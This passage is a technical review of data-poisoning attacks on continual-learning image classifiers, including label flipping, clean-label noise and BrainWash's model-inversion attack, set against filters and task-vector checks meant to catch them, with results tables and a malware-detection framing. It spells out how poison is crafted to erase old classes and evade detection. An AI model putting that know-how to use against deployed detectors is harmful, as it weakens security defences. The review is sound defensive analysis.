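- **Gray-box:** the attacker knows the model's architecture but not its parameters. In place of the exact old training data, the attacker has other examples of the same kind and uses them to train a substitute model, which supplies the gradients.
- **Black-box:** the attacker does not know the architecture either, and trains a substitute of a different design.

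Even the white-box attacker does not see EWC's importance estimates or the model that generates replayed images. Liu and Ditzler withheld these so that the attack would not depend on one training method. An attack tailored to a particular defence might do better.

An attacker can flip labels without knowing anything about the model. For malware, the old samples may be easier to supply than the false labels, because attackers have their own old programs. An attacker without old data could try the approach in *BrainWash* (2023), which approximately reconstructs that data from the model.

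### Results on the targeted task

Each experiment had five tasks. The attacker targeted the first task and placed the poison in the last two, where it made up 1, 3 or 5% of each task's training data. On Rotation MNIST, where the tasks are the same digits turned to five different angles, the 5% rate amounts to about 2% of all the training data.

Liu and Ditzler attacked three regularisation-based methods on Rotation MNIST: EWC, online EWC and synaptic intelligence (SI). Online EWC keeps a single running estimate of parameter importance instead of one for each task. SI estimates importance from how much each parameter helped to reduce the loss during training. Liu and Ditzler also attacked deep generative replay on Rotation MNIST and on three datasets divided into pairs of classes: Split MNIST, Split SVHN (house numbers from street photographs) and Split CIFAR-10 (photographs of animals and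 vehicles).

The table shows accuracy on clean images from the first task after training on all five tasks, averaged over ten runs. Figures separated by slashes are for poisoned shares of 1%, 3% and 5%.

| Method and dataset | No poison | Label flipping | Clean-label, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative replay, Rotation MNIST | 93.3% | 49.6 / 22.4 / 16.5% | 87.3 / 84.7 / 83.4% |
| Generative replay, Split MNIST | 87.1% | 22.9 / 8.9 / 4.3% | 71.9 / 68.0 / 65.7% |
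| Generative replay, Split SVHN | 71.0% | 35.5 / 20.1 / 14.7% | 68.8 / 65.0 / 59.8% |
| EWC, Rotation MNIST | 63.2% | 60.8 / 41.1 / 33.0% | 59.7 / 58.2 / 55.7% |
| Online EWC, Rotation MNIST | 64.8% | 54.0 / 41.9 / 32.4% | 62.0 / 58.2 / 52.3% |
| SI, Rotation MNIST | 54.5% | 44.7 / 29.5 / 21.4% | 52.8 / 49.3 / 42.4% |

Label flipping severely damaged generative replay in two tasks with only 1% of the data poisoned. At 5% on Rotation MNIST, it lowered accuracy by 77 points, while the clean-label attack lowered it by 10. The clean-label attack had its largest effect in the table on Split MNIST, where accuracy fell by 15 points at 1% and 21 at 5%, so altering more images did limited extra damage.

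With EWC, 1% of either kind of poison changed accuracy by no more than the measurement uncertainty. Label flipping became much more harmful at 3%. Liu and Ditzler conclude that generative replay is more vulnerable than the regularisation-based methods, although replaying correct memories might be expected to counteract false ones. The comparison is confounded because they used a convolutional network with replay and a simpler network with the other methods. The replay model's accuracy also started 30 points higher than EWC's, so it had further to fall.

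The difference does have a plausible explanation. In deep generative replay, the previous version of the model labels the generated images. If the model learns wrong labels for A during task 4, it can give those labels to the generated images of A that it rehearses during task 5. Liu and Ditzler did not test this explanation.

With 1% flipped labels, accuracy on Split CIFAR-10 fell only from 78.3% to 76.9%, and the three clean-label versions reduced it to between 76.8% and 77.3%. These losses are about as large as the uncertainty in the results. The near-collapse on Split MNIST at the same share did not occur on the photographs in Split CIFAR-10.

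Damage to the other tasks was usually small. With 5% flipped labels on Split MNIST, accuracy fell by about a point on the second task and hardly changed on the newest, so an operator who tested only the newest classes would have noticed nothing. Average accuracy over all five tasks fell from 93.6% to 77.2%. Other tasks suffered more on Rotation MNIST, where the second task lost eight points with the same share of flipped labels, perhaps because its digits resemble the targeted ones.

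Liu and Ditzler report that the white-box version did the most damage of the three clean-label versions. Their figures support this for generative replay on Rotation MNIST, where 5% poison left 83.4% accuracy in the white-box version, 85.0% in the gray-box and 87.0% in the black-box. On Split SVHN, however, the black-box version did the most damage at every share of poison, although most of the differences were within the uncertainty. Access to the exact model seems to have mattered little, so keeping the parameters secret may not protect a defender much, though even the black-box attacker had examples of the old task.

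The experiments measure final accuracy immediately after the second poisoned task, so they don't show whether a later clean update would undo some of the damage.

### Larger doses in the 2022 experiments

Li and Ditzler used a white-box, clean-label attack to poison 5 to 20% of the training data in every task after the first. For comparison, they also inserted examples of the first task with flipped labels, at a share of 10%. On Rotation MNIST, accuracy with EWC fell from 73.2% to 67.1% when the clean-label attack altered 20% of the images in each later task. Label flipping at a 10% share reduced it to 34.0%. The clean-label attack hurt SI more than EWC, reducing its accuracy from 59.0% to 44.8%.

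They suggest that EWC resisted better than SI and online EWC because it keeps separate importance estimates for each task, which hold the parameters closer to values that worked for the first task. Their other dataset, MNIST Fellowship, gives this hypothesis little support. It consists of digits, then pictures of clothing, then handwritten Japanese characters. With 15% clean-label poison, accuracy on the digits fell by 11 to 14 points for all three methods. Label-flipped poison at 10% reduced it to between 2.6% and 4.8%.

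(At 20% poison, their table prints identical accuracies and uncertainties for EWC and online EWC on all three Fellowship tasks. This is probably a copying error, so the 15% results are safer to use.)

A much larger supply of altered images therefore did not make up for having to keep the labels correct. The clean-label attack clearly worked, but in these experiments it did far less damage than label flipping at equal shares of 3% or more, except perhaps on the photographs.

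### When 4% accuracy is not erasure

An accuracy of 4.3% on Split MNIST could mean that the network has almost completely forgotten the first two digits. This depends on which answers the network can give, which *PACOL* never states outright.

*Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019), which Liu and Ditzler cite for their setting, describes some versions of Split MNIST with a separate output layer for each pair of digits and others with one layer for all tasks. A single layer may have ten classes, one for each digit, or only two. *On Sequential Bayesian Inference for Continual Learning* (2023) points out that with two classes, the network is in effect separating even digits from odd ones.

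Liu and Ditzler call each task a binary classification problem and describe label flipping as swapping two labels. But they also write that labels follow the images' original categories and that the network can predict classes without knowing the task, which sounds more like a single choice among ten classes.

A separate output layer for each task seems unlikely, because false labels in tasks 4 and 5 would then train the outputs for those tasks and affect the first task's output only indirectly. The 2022 experiments also used one output layer for all tasks. The model probably chose between two answers rather than ten, because without poisoning it scored between 67% and 89% on each of the five CIFAR-10 pairs. Those scores would be remarkably high for a ten-way choice among photographs when the model can rehearse the earlier classes only with generated images. A shared two-way output is therefore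 the most likely reading, but it is an inference.

On that reading, a network that could no longer tell 0 from 1 would score about 50%. The poisoned network scored 4.3%, so it gave 95.7% of the images the opposite label. Reversing its answers for those two digits would make it 95.7% accurate, compared with 87.1% for the unpoisoned model. On Split SVHN, reversing the answers after 5% poisoning would give 85.3%, compared with 71.0% without poison. The flipped examples probably helped the network tell the two digits apart, because they were real images from the old task with consistently reversed labels.

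So the network could still tell these classes apart but had learned to attach the wrong names to them, the second of the four faults described in the opening section. If the network could choose among ten answers after all, 4.3% would still be below the 10% expected from guessing, but only a confusion matrix could show whether the two digits had swapped names.

The clean-label attack left 64% to 67% accuracy on Split MNIST at 5%, which is closer to chance than 4.3%. It may have blurred the distinction more, even though it reduced accuracy less. But a network can also reach 65% by choosing one answer too often while its internal features remain intact. Neither paper reports a confusion matrix or a linear probe that would show which happened.

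If a detector outputs only "malicious" or "benign", a complete swap would make it let the old threats through and flag the old benign samples. Those false alarms might well alert the operator, so an attacker who wanted to stay hidden would relabel only the malicious samples as benign. These experiments did not test that one-sided attack. The operator could not fix a swap by reversing the detector's output, because the same output would still be correct for the other tasks. Retraining on some correctly labelled old samples looks promising if the detector still separates the classes, but Liu and Ditzler did not try it.

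The results on Rotation MNIST need a different interpretation because the network chooses among ten digits. Its 16.5% accuracy after 5% flipping is slightly above the 10% expected from guessing, and wrong labels scattered over nine other digits do not simply reverse its answers. How much knowledge survived is unknown.

### Catching the poison with outlier filters

Liu and Ditzler also tested whether an operator could remove the poison before training. They poisoned 1% of one task's data, then used four filters to discard between 1% and 5% of the task's data. One experiment used only the digits 0 and 1 from Rotation MNIST, and the other used two tasks from Split CIFAR-10.

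The simplest filter removes the samples furthest from the mean of their labelled class. A one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary around most of the data and discards what falls outside. An isolation forest splits the data at random and flags samples that few splits separate from the rest. The local outlier factor compares the density of the data around a sample with the density around its neighbours.

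The filters could work on raw pixels, on a compressed map of the data, or on features from the second-to-last layer of the network trained on the first task. The table shows the percentage of poisoned samples that each filter caught using the network features when it was allowed to discard 5% of the data.

| Filter | Flipped labels, digits | Clean-label, digits | Flipped labels, photographs | Clean-label, photographs |
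|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from class mean | 96.4% | 7.9% | 57.6% | 4.5% |
| One-class SVM | 66.0% | 18.2% | 52.9% | 57.7% |
| Isolation forest | 81.7% | 6.8% | 59.4% | 2.6% |
| Local outlier factor | 29.8% | 7.6% | 16.5% | 2.9% |

Discarding 5% of the data at random would catch 5% of the poison on average. Most of the filters did little better than that against the clean-label attack, and three did worse on the photographs. The one-class SVM was the exception, catching more than half of the altered photographs. Liu and Ditzler call this surprising and offer no explanation. The same filter caught only 16.9% of them when it worked on raw pixels.

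Flipped labels were easy to find among the digits. A 0 labelled as a 1 lies far from the other images labelled 1, and the distance filter caught 98.5% of such samples even from raw pixels. On photographs, the same filter caught only 10.3% from raw pixels, because pixel values are a much weaker guide to what a photograph shows. Using network features instead raised this to 57.6%.

Filtering can also remove legitimate data. If 1% of the data are poisoned and the operator discards 5%, at least four in every five discarded samples are legitimate. In a security dataset, the unusual samples may include the new variants that the detector is supposed to learn from the update. Liu and Ditzler report how much poison the filters caught but not the accuracy of models trained on the remaining data, so the benefit to the old task is unknown.

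A flipped example does so much harm because its label contradicts what the image shows, but a filter or a human reviewer can notice the same contradiction. An altered image with a correct label avoids the contradiction, but limiting the alteration also limits how closely the image's gradient can match the harmful one. *PoiCGAN* (2026) describes a similar trade-off between damage and concealment in federated learning, where several parties train a shared model without pooling their data. Clean-label attacks there often fail because the altered features are not distinct enough for the model to learn, while label flipping makes a malicious participant's model obviously abnormal.

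An operator could also check new labels against the previous version of the detector. If that version confidently identifies a new sample as family A but the supplied label is "benign", someone should review the label before training. This check targets flipped labels more directly than a general outlier filter does, provided that the previous version has not been poisoned. It would probably miss the clean-label attack, because those samples belong to the new class and are correctly labelled.

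## Poisoning without the old data: BrainWash

The clean-label attacker in *PACOL* needs examples of the class they want the model to forget. An outsider may have none, and some operators delete old data to save space or protect privacy. *BrainWash*, by Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues, describes an attacker who extracts a usable substitute for this data from the trained model.

A year earlier, in *Training Time Adversarial Attack Aiming the Vulnerability of Continual Learning*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2022) studied an attacker who has the training data for every task and the model from just before the last update. The attacker trains a second network to produce noise for the new task's images. To train it, the attacker simulates the update, including the operator's penalty on parameter changes, and adjusts the noise to raise the loss on one chosen old task. The attacker also penalizes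 changes to the model's answers on the other old tasks.

Han and colleagues tested this on five versions of MNIST with differently shuffled pixels, adding noise to the fifth. Accuracy on the first version fell from 90.3% to 60.1% under EWC and from 91.0% to 51.9% under synaptic intelligence (SI). With random noise instead, it was 86.6% under EWC and 91.5% under SI. Accuracy on each of the other tasks, including the new one, fell by less than three points. Results on Split MNIST were much weaker. Under EWC, accuracy fell by only five points on the targeted first task but by 16 on the second, which the attack was meant to spare. The unattacked model's accuracy on the third task was already down to 12.5%, so this was a poor setting for measuring induced forgetting.

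Han and colleagues argue that an operator without old data can check only the new task, where nothing would look wrong. BrainWash makes the same assumption about the operator, but assumes that the attacker has no old data either.

### Rebuilding old examples from the model

The attacker has the data for task T and the model's parameters after training on the first T − 1 tasks, but does not know which continual learning method the operator uses. In the main experiments, the model has a shared feature extractor (the backbone) and a separate output layer (a head) for each task.

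The first step is model inversion, which means reconstructing approximate training data from a trained model. The attacker picks an old class, holds the network fixed and alters the pixels of an image until the network confidently assigns it to that class. In symbols, with x̂ for the reconstruction, ŷ for the chosen class and θ* for the trained parameters, the attacker solves

minimise over x̂: L(x̂, ŷ; θ*) + R_image(x̂) + R_stats(x̂)

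The first term alone is not enough, because many meaningless patterns also produce confident answers. R_image favours smooth images by penalising large pixel values and sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. R_stats uses the batch normalisation layers found in many image networks, which store the running mean and variance of the signals that passed through them during training. The attacker looks for a set of reconstructions that produces similar means and variances.

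For EWC on CIFAR-100, Abbasi and colleagues compared attacks that used reconstructions of the old images with one that used the real images. Forgetting (backward transfer with its sign reversed) was 5.2 points after a clean update, 28.2 after the attack with real images, 28.8 with reconstructions made using the extra terms, and 23.6 with reconstructions made without them. Deleting the old data therefore did not protect the model from someone who had its parameters. The reconstructions don't need to closely resemble the real images, because the attacker only uses them to estimate how changing the parameters would affect the old tasks.

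### Choosing the noise

In the second step, the attacker adds noise δ to the new images x and leaves their labels y correct. The problem has two levels:

maximise over δ: Σ L(x̂, ŷ; θ̃(δ)), summed over the reconstructions

where θ̃(δ) minimises Σ L(x + δ, y; θ), summed over the new task

subject to |δ| < ε at every pixel

At the lower level, the operator trains the model on the altered images. At the upper level, the attacker chooses the noise to make the resulting model perform as badly as possible on the reconstructions.

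Solving this exactly would mean working backwards through an entire training run for every adjustment to the noise. Abbasi and colleagues replace the run with a single training step:

θ̃(δ) ≈ θ* − η ∇θ Σ L(x + δ, y; θ*)

The attacker calculates how each pixel of noise affects the loss on the reconstructions after this step, adjusts the noise, and repeats from the same θ*. The new head starts from fresh random values each time, presumably so the noise does not depend on one set of starting values.

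This search is closely related to the gradient conflict described in the opening section, because the attacker wants noise that makes the new data's gradient point against the old data's. *PACOL* seeks a similar direction by imitating a mislabelled example. But the old data's gradient may be small, because training has already reduced the loss on the old tasks. BrainWash calculates the loss after the step instead of using a first-order approximation, so it can also exploit the curvature of the loss.

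The attacker does not know which method the operator uses, so the simulated step leaves out the operator's penalty on parameter changes. With EWC, this omission does not change the simulated step, because the attacker simulates only the first step from θ*, where the penalty's gradient is zero. The penalty does affect later steps, once the parameters have moved away from θ*.

The objective above belongs to what Abbasi and colleagues call the "reckless" attacker, who does not care whether the model learns the new task. The "cautious" attacker expects the operator to check the new task and therefore maximises

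Σ L(x̂, ŷ; θ̃(δ)) − β Σ L(x, y; θ̃(δ))

The second sum runs over the clean new images, and β sets how much weight the attacker gives to classifying them well.

### Harm to the earlier tasks

Abbasi and colleagues used three sets of photographs. They divided CIFAR-100 and the somewhat larger images of miniImageNet into ten tasks of ten classes each, and tinyImageNet into 20 tasks of ten classes. The operator used one of five regularisation-based methods, with the penalty strength tuned for each:

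- EWC
- Memory Aware Synapses (MAS)
- Riemannian Walk (RWALK)
- AFEC, which is designed to forget old knowledge that interferes with the new task
- ANCL, which uses an auxiliary network to balance stability and plasticity

The attacker altered every image in the last task. The table shows the results on CIFAR-100 for ε = 0.3, or 30% of the brightness range. Each cell gives backward transfer in percentage points, with accuracy on clean images from the new task in brackets.

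| Last update | EWC | AFEC | ANCL | MAS | RWALK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | −5.2 (68.3%) | −2.9 (65.6%) | −0.1 (81.5%) | −1.8 (62.6%) | −6.0 (70.1%) |
| Random noise | −12.2 (57.5%) | −14.4 (52.4%) | −3.6 (68.5%) | −9.6 (67.5%) | −25.5 (48.8%) |
| Cautious attack | −24.7 (42.2%) | −24.2 (49.0%) | −6.2 (53.8%) | −22.8 (50.7%) | −32.5 (47.0%) |
| Reckless attack | −29.1 (25.5%) | −24.6 (36.9%) | −30.4 (44.3%) | −17.9 (45.0%) | −21.6 (53.5%) |

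Only the last task differs between the rows, so subtracting the clean figure gives the harm due to the noise. Under EWC, the nine earlier tasks lost an average of 23.9 points to the reckless attack. They lost 7.0 points to random noise within the same limit, so about 30% of the damage required no optimisation.

Random noise harmed RWALK more than the reckless attack did. On miniImageNet, it also did slightly more harm than the cautious attack, with backward transfer of −22.6 against −21.4. Random noise was not always this damaging, but a result at ε = 0.3 is weak evidence of the attacker's skill unless it is compared with random noise.

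The smaller limit of ε = 0.1 gives better evidence that the optimisation works. There, random noise changed backward transfer by less than three points in all 15 combinations of method and dataset, while the reckless attack lowered it by between 3.5 and 23.6. For EWC on CIFAR-100, the figures were −5.2 for the clean update, −5.1 for random noise, −9.5 for the cautious attack and −12.6 for the reckless one. The attack clearly beats random noise at this limit, but the loss is much smaller than the headline result. (Even 0.1 is a fairly generous limit, equal to the larger of the two in *PACOL*.)

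Under MAS and RWALK, the reckless attack caused less forgetting than the cautious one. This is odd because the reckless attacker aims only to cause forgetting, so an exact solution to that problem should cause at least as much as the cautious attack. The one-step simulation may have approximated the full training run poorly, or the results may vary from run to run. Abbasi and colleagues report no uncertainties, so small differences between methods are weak evidence.

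That also applies to their suggestion that ANCL and RWALK resist the attack best, which they base on miniImageNet. On CIFAR-100, the reckless attack did more harm under ANCL than under any other method. Under ANCL, the attack lowered backward transfer from −0.1 to −30.4 with a ResNet-18, and from −7.0 to −17.6 with a network of a different design.

### How cautious is the cautious attack?

New-task accuracy was higher under the cautious attacker than under the reckless one in 25 of the 30 combinations of method, dataset and noise limit, but it was often still poor. For EWC on CIFAR-100 at ε = 0.3, it was 42.2%, compared with 68.3% after a clean update. An operator who knew roughly what accuracy to expect on a new task would probably investigate.

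However, the operator may not see that 42.2%, because it was measured on clean test images. Operators usually set aside part of the incoming data for validation, as Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*. If all the incoming data is poisoned, the validation images are too, and the model may do quite well on them.

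Abbasi and colleagues also compared the reckless attack with three poisoning methods that were not designed for continual learning, again using EWC on CIFAR-100.

| Poison | Backward transfer | New-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | −5.2 | 68.3% |
| DeepConfuse | −19.4 | 10.0% |
| Unlearnable Examples | −21.4 | 3.7% |
| MetaPoison | −22.9 | 35.3% |
| BrainWash, reckless | −29.1 | 25.5% |

Unlearnable Examples, a method for altering data so that a model trained on them learns nothing useful, caused about two thirds as much extra forgetting as BrainWash. MetaPoison caused about three quarters as much. So a large part of the harm seems to come from training a shared network on badly corrupted data, whatever the corruption was meant to achieve. Aiming the noise at the old tasks added to that harm. Unlearnable Examples differed more clearly from BrainWash on the new task, where it practically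 destroyed the model's performance.

### A tenth of the data, or all of it

When the attacker alters the last of ten equal tasks, 10% of all the training data is poisoned. With the 20 tasks of tinyImageNet, the share is 5%. In both cases, every image in the last task is poisoned, and because these methods do not replay old images, the operator's training run on that task contains no clean ones. *PACOL*, by contrast, poisons only 1 to 5% of a task.

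In a separate experiment, Abbasi and colleagues divided CIFAR-100 into five tasks and varied how much of the last one they poisoned. They express the poisoned share, which they call the injection rate, as a percentage of the whole dataset, so 20% means the entire last task and 2% means a tenth of it. Forgetting increased with both the injection rate and the noise limit. They conclude that a minimal injection rate can still cause effective forgetting, but the poisoned share of the incoming batch is five times the rate they report.

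Abbasi and colleagues also split CIFAR-100 into 20 tasks of five classes and attacked the tenth, fifteenth or twentieth. Forgetting was 17.5, 14.6 and 14.0 points respectively, compared with about 1.4 to 2.2 after clean updates. They attribute the decline to the falling share of poisoned data, since one task is 10% of ten tasks but 5% of 20. That share is calculated over all tasks so far, but the update itself consisted entirely of poisoned images in each case. A more likely reason is that the same amount of noise had to damage more old tasks, although the experiment can't separate this from other effects of a longer sequence.

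### Why a stronger penalty was a poor defence

Penalising parameter changes more heavily, an obvious defence if those changes cause forgetting, gave little protection against BrainWash. Abbasi and colleagues trained models with EWC on nine CIFAR-100 tasks at various penalty strengths λ, then poisoned the tenth. The attack increased forgetting at every strength. Very high values of λ made it slightly less effective but considerably reduced the model's overall performance.

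A simple calculation shows the difficulty. Suppose that the new data push parameter i with a constant gradient gᵢ. Training then minimises gᵢdᵢ + λIᵢdᵢ², where dᵢ is the distance the parameter moves, and the solution is

dᵢ = −gᵢ / (2λIᵢ)

If the operator raises λ tenfold, every parameter moves a tenth as far, whether the gradient came from useful data or from poison. This is because EWC weights its penalty by each parameter's importance Iᵢ, regardless of which data produced the gradient.

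The same penalty applied during the earlier updates. A model trained with a very large λ from the start has trouble learning its second, third and later tasks, so it has less accuracy to lose when it is trained on poisoned data. Some of the apparent protection at high λ may therefore come from how forgetting is measured, since backward transfer counts only losses from the accuracy the model once had.

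Pawlak and colleagues found something similar with a cruder attack that blurs the images of half the classes in one task. They used learning without forgetting, a method that penalises changes in the network's outputs instead of its parameters. Raising the penalty tenfold increased the harm to earlier tasks from 3.1 to 7.1 points. They attribute this to the model performing better on earlier tasks under a strong penalty, so it has more performance to lose. The harm to later tasks fell from 12.6 to 7.4 points, because a model that changes less learns less from bad data.

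### With replay and a single output layer

The main experiments do not use replay, and at test time the model is told which task each image belongs to so that it can use the right head. Normally, however, the operator of a malware or intrusion detector can keep old samples, and the detector has to choose among all known classes at once.

Abbasi and colleagues tested a setting closer to this, using CIFAR-100 with one head for all classes and a replay buffer of 1,000 images. They ran the reckless attack at ε = 0.3 against ordinary experience replay (ER) and ER-ACE, a variant that computes the loss on new and replayed images separately so that new classes displace old ones less.

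| Last update | ER | ER-ACE |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | −18.9 (71.2%) | −9.8 (80.1%) |
| BrainWash with reconstructions | −23.1 (53.8%) | −16.6 (55.1%) |
| BrainWash with access to the buffer | −27.7 (49.5%) | −17.0 (55.9%) |

When the attacker used reconstructions, the attack added 4.2 points of forgetting under ER and 6.8 under ER-ACE, far less than the 23.9 under EWC. An attacker who could read the buffer but not change it did better against ER, but hardly any better against ER-ACE.

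Abbasi and colleagues report no random-noise result here, which is a serious gap. At the same limit, random noise lowered accuracy on the earlier CIFAR-100 tasks by 3.5 to 19.5 points under the five penalty-based methods. Replay would probably reduce that harm too, but random noise could still account for much of the 4.2 to 6.8 points. The experiment also introduced replay and the single head together, so it is unclear which weakened the attack. On this evidence, BrainWash is a strong attack on models without replay, but its strength against models with replay is uncertain.

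Separate heads also restrict the kind of forgetting. Training on the new task does not change the old heads, so all the damage comes from changes to the backbone, which no longer produces the features the old heads were trained on. Retraining the old heads on a few clean examples might recover much of the lost accuracy, if the changed features still separate the old classes. Abbasi and colleagues did not try this.

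If the attack damages the backbone, freezing the old part of it should help. Kluss and Bunzel provide some support for this in a class-incremental setting. In one of their attacks, the attacker alters images of a new class so that the model associates them with the class it learned just before. This worsened forgetting in more than 60% of the updates they tested with ER-ACE and with iCaRL, another replay method. It did not do so with the method that freezes its old feature extractors, although that model still failed to learn the attacked class.

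### Who could carry out the attack

BrainWash requires the exact parameters of the model shortly before an update and the ability to alter the data for that update. A company that installs its detector on customers' machines gives an attacker a chance to extract the parameters, but that attacker would normally supply only a fraction of the new samples. An outside contractor who prepares the data might be able to alter all of them. (An attacker without access to the model has to use cruder changes, such as the blurring mentioned above.)

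The attacker must also be able to make small changes almost anywhere in the input. Slightly altering every pixel leaves a photograph recognisable, but slightly altering every byte of a program would usually break it. None of these experiments used security data, so they do not show how much of the effect would remain if the attacker could not make such changes freely.

BrainWash, like Han and colleagues, also assumes that the operator has kept no examples of the old tasks for testing. That is reasonable where privacy rules require deletion, but a security company can often keep a test set of known threats. An average loss of 24 points would be obvious even on a small test set. The targeted attack by Han and colleagues would be less obvious in an overall score. When the first task lost 30 points under EWC, average accuracy over the five tasks fell only from 94.8% to 88.0%.

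## Poisoning a single update: effects on earlier and later classes

The attacker in *BrainWash* needs the model's current parameters to craft the noise. Pawlak and colleagues studied a weaker attacker, who can alter the images of one task but has no access to the model or to the data of any earlier or later task. They call this single-task poisoning. It harmed classes the model learned both before and after the poisoned update, provided that the operator kept no old examples.

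### Corrupting one batch of images

The attacker applies ordinary image corruptions, such as blur, noise, pixelation or reduced contrast, and doesn't change the labels. The corruptions aren't optimised, so the attack needs no gradients and no copy of the model. In the BASE version, the attacker applies the same corruption to every image in the task. In BAIT, the attacker corrupts every image in half of the task's classes and leaves the rest clean.

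Pawlak and colleagues attacked EWC, learning without forgetting (LwF) and learning without memorizing (LwM). LwM adds to LwF a penalty on changes in which parts of an image the network relies on. They split CIFAR-10 into five pairs of classes and poisoned the third pair. They split CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet into six tasks, with half of the classes in the first, and poisoned the fourth. BASE poisoned 100% of the targeted task, which is 20% of the training data on CIFAR-10 and 10% on the other two datasets. BAIT poisoned half as much.

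The table shows accuracy on clean test images after the whole sequence, averaged over five runs. In each cell, the figure before the arrow is for training without poison, and the two after it are for BASE and BAIT, both with blurred images.

| Method and dataset | Earlier tasks | Poisoned task | Later tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LwF, CIFAR-10 | 62.3% → 59.1 / 43.8% | 50.2% → 39.9 / 41.9% | 63.9% → 65.4 / 50.2% |
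| LwM, CIFAR-100 | 31.1% → 18.1 / 23.6% | 62.2% → 46.7 / 45.1% | 70.1% → 69.4 / 62.1% |
| LwF, Tiny ImageNet | 23.0% → 12.5 / 17.5% | 47.3% → 23.3 / 33.9% | 65.9% → 58.6 / 62.0% |
| EWC, CIFAR-10 | 11.6% → 15.0 / 3.7% | 20.0% → 4.2 / 16.7% | 24.0% → 29.5 / 24.9% |
| All data at once, CIFAR-10 | 93.4% → 94.1 / 93.8% | 93.6% → 0.1 / 46.2% | 92.4% → 93.1 / 92.7% |

The last row is the control, in which the network trained on all the data together. Blurring the training images of two classes almost destroyed its ability to recognise clean images of those classes, probably because it learned to treat blur as their distinguishing feature. Its recognition of the other eight classes did not get worse. In continual learning, the same blurred images did less harm to recognition of their own classes but also harmed recognition of the others.

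Pawlak and colleagues attribute the spread to isolation, since during the poisoned update the model sees no clean images of other classes that would keep its features stable. With LwF, there is probably a more specific reason too. LwF penalizes differences between the old and new models' outputs on the incoming images. If those images are blurred, the penalty preserves the model's responses to blurred images, but its responses to clean ones can drift.

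Damage to later tasks is harder to explain, because their images were clean. BAIT caused most of it. Pawlak and colleagues suggest that a false association between blur and certain classes makes it harder to learn useful patterns afterwards. They also conclude that BAIT is the stronger attack even though it alters fewer images. That holds for later tasks on the two CIFAR datasets under LwF and LwM, but on Tiny ImageNet, BASE did more harm in every column.

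EWC is a poor test of the attack because, even without poison, its accuracy on the earlier CIFAR-10 tasks ended at 11.6% and could not fall much further. Its CIFAR-100 results show that a final score can hide earlier damage. Immediately after the poisoned update, one of the attacks had lowered accuracy on earlier tasks by 12.6 points. By the end of the sequence the difference had disappeared, because the unpoisoned model had forgotten about as much. An operator would still have been worse off during the two updates in between.

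Pawlak and colleagues found that poisoning did less damage to the other tasks when they spread five kinds of corruption over the poisoned classes than when they used the same kind for all of them. The mildest corruptions had a negligible effect, much like the random distortions that engineers deliberately add to training images.

### A few clean images go a long way

On CIFAR-100, corrupting 80% of the images in half of the task's classes did much less damage than corrupting all of them. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so about 100 clean images per class were enough to weaken the attack. Results were similar in further tests that varied the strength of the corruption and the share of images corrupted. When less than 90% of a class's images were corrupted, even the strongest corruption had a negligible effect.

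This attacker knows very little but must control almost all the data the operator receives about a class, as a contractor who prepares the batch might. A faulty sensor or conversion program could do the same damage without an attacker.

Storing old examples stopped the harm from spreading to other tasks. With a replay buffer of 2,000 images and otherwise plain training, BASE changed accuracy on the earlier and later CIFAR-10 tasks by less than a point, while accuracy on the poisoned pair fell from 74.8% to zero. Pawlak and colleagues warn that this test overstates how well replay works, because it assumes that an attacker who poisons only one task leaves the buffer clean. Still, replay is a realistic option for malware detectors. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) lists retraining on batches of new and old data among the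 standard responses to changing malware. For an operator who retrains this way, the realistic danger from single-task poisoning is that the detector will keep recognizing old families but fail to learn the new ones.

### Measuring the direction of an update

Since the operator's validation images may come from the same poisoned batch, Pawlak and colleagues examine what the batch does to the model. They use the task vector, which is the difference between the parameters after and before training on task t:

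τ_t = θ_t − θ_{t−1}

The angle α between two task vectors u and v, where cos α = ⟨u, v⟩ / (|u| |v|), measures how differently two rounds of training moved the model. Training on corrupted images should move it in an unusual direction, so the operator flags an update when the angle exceeds a threshold. (*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* also proposes a check on pairs of consecutive updates.)

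To set the threshold, the operator needs one early task that is known to be clean. The operator trains on it several times with different random seeds, records the angle each time, and takes either the largest value or a lower one, such as the 90th percentile. A lower threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. These are the results for LwF on CIFAR-100:

| Threshold | Clean tasks wrongly flagged | BASE attacks caught | BAIT attacks caught |
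|---|---|---|---|
| Largest clean angle | 2.2% | 80% | 60% |
| 90th percentile | 2.2% | 85% | 70% |
| 75th percentile | 20% | 95% | 80% |

Pawlak and colleagues describe the test set as 92% clean and 8% poisoned, but their published percentages are inconsistent with that mix and exactly match 45 clean tasks and 20 poisoned ones. The overall accuracies they quote, 92.3% for BASE and 86.2% for BAIT, depend on the mix. With 45 clean tasks, the 2.2% false-alarm rate is a single false alarm. If that rate held for a detector with weekly updates, the operator would have to investigate about one clean update a year, which seems tolerable. At the 75th percentile, it would be ten a year.

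Missing 30 to 40% of BAIT attacks is a more serious weakness, though the check takes little extra work if the operator already saves each version of the model. The tests were also favourable to the check. Pawlak and colleagues set the threshold using a clean task chosen partly because it had the same number of classes as the tasks under test. Real updates vary in size, and an unusual but legitimate malware family could also move the parameters in an unusual direction. The attacker in the tests also wasn't trying to avoid the check. An attacker who knew the model could probably look for poison that kept the angle small, since the more elaborate attacks in earlier sections already optimise against a simulated update.

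### Losing a family and never learning one

*FARM* (2026) points out that new malware may belong to a known family or to one that no detector has seen. The detector in the earlier example knows families A and B and is about to learn C. Suppose that D will appear a month later. An attacker who poisons the update on C might reduce recall on A from 95% to 10%. Alternatively, the attacker might leave recall on A unchanged but impair the detector's ability to learn D. The operator would then train on clean samples of D and get a detector that flags only 10% of them.

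Recall ends up the same for families A and D, but backward transfer reflects only the failure on A. A contributes −0.85 to the sum, while D contributes nothing because its accuracy never fell. An operator who monitors only forgetting would miss the failure on D, so they also need to monitor each class's accuracy just after its own update.

Repair also differs between the two classes. The previous version of the detector still recognises A, so the operator can restore that version or use it to find what changed. No earlier version recognised D, so there is none to restore. The operator will also tend to look for the fault in the samples of D, which are not the cause. Collecting more samples of D may not help if the replay buffer still holds mislabelled samples from the earlier update, because the detector rehearses those at every update.

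### Swapping labels and images with a future class

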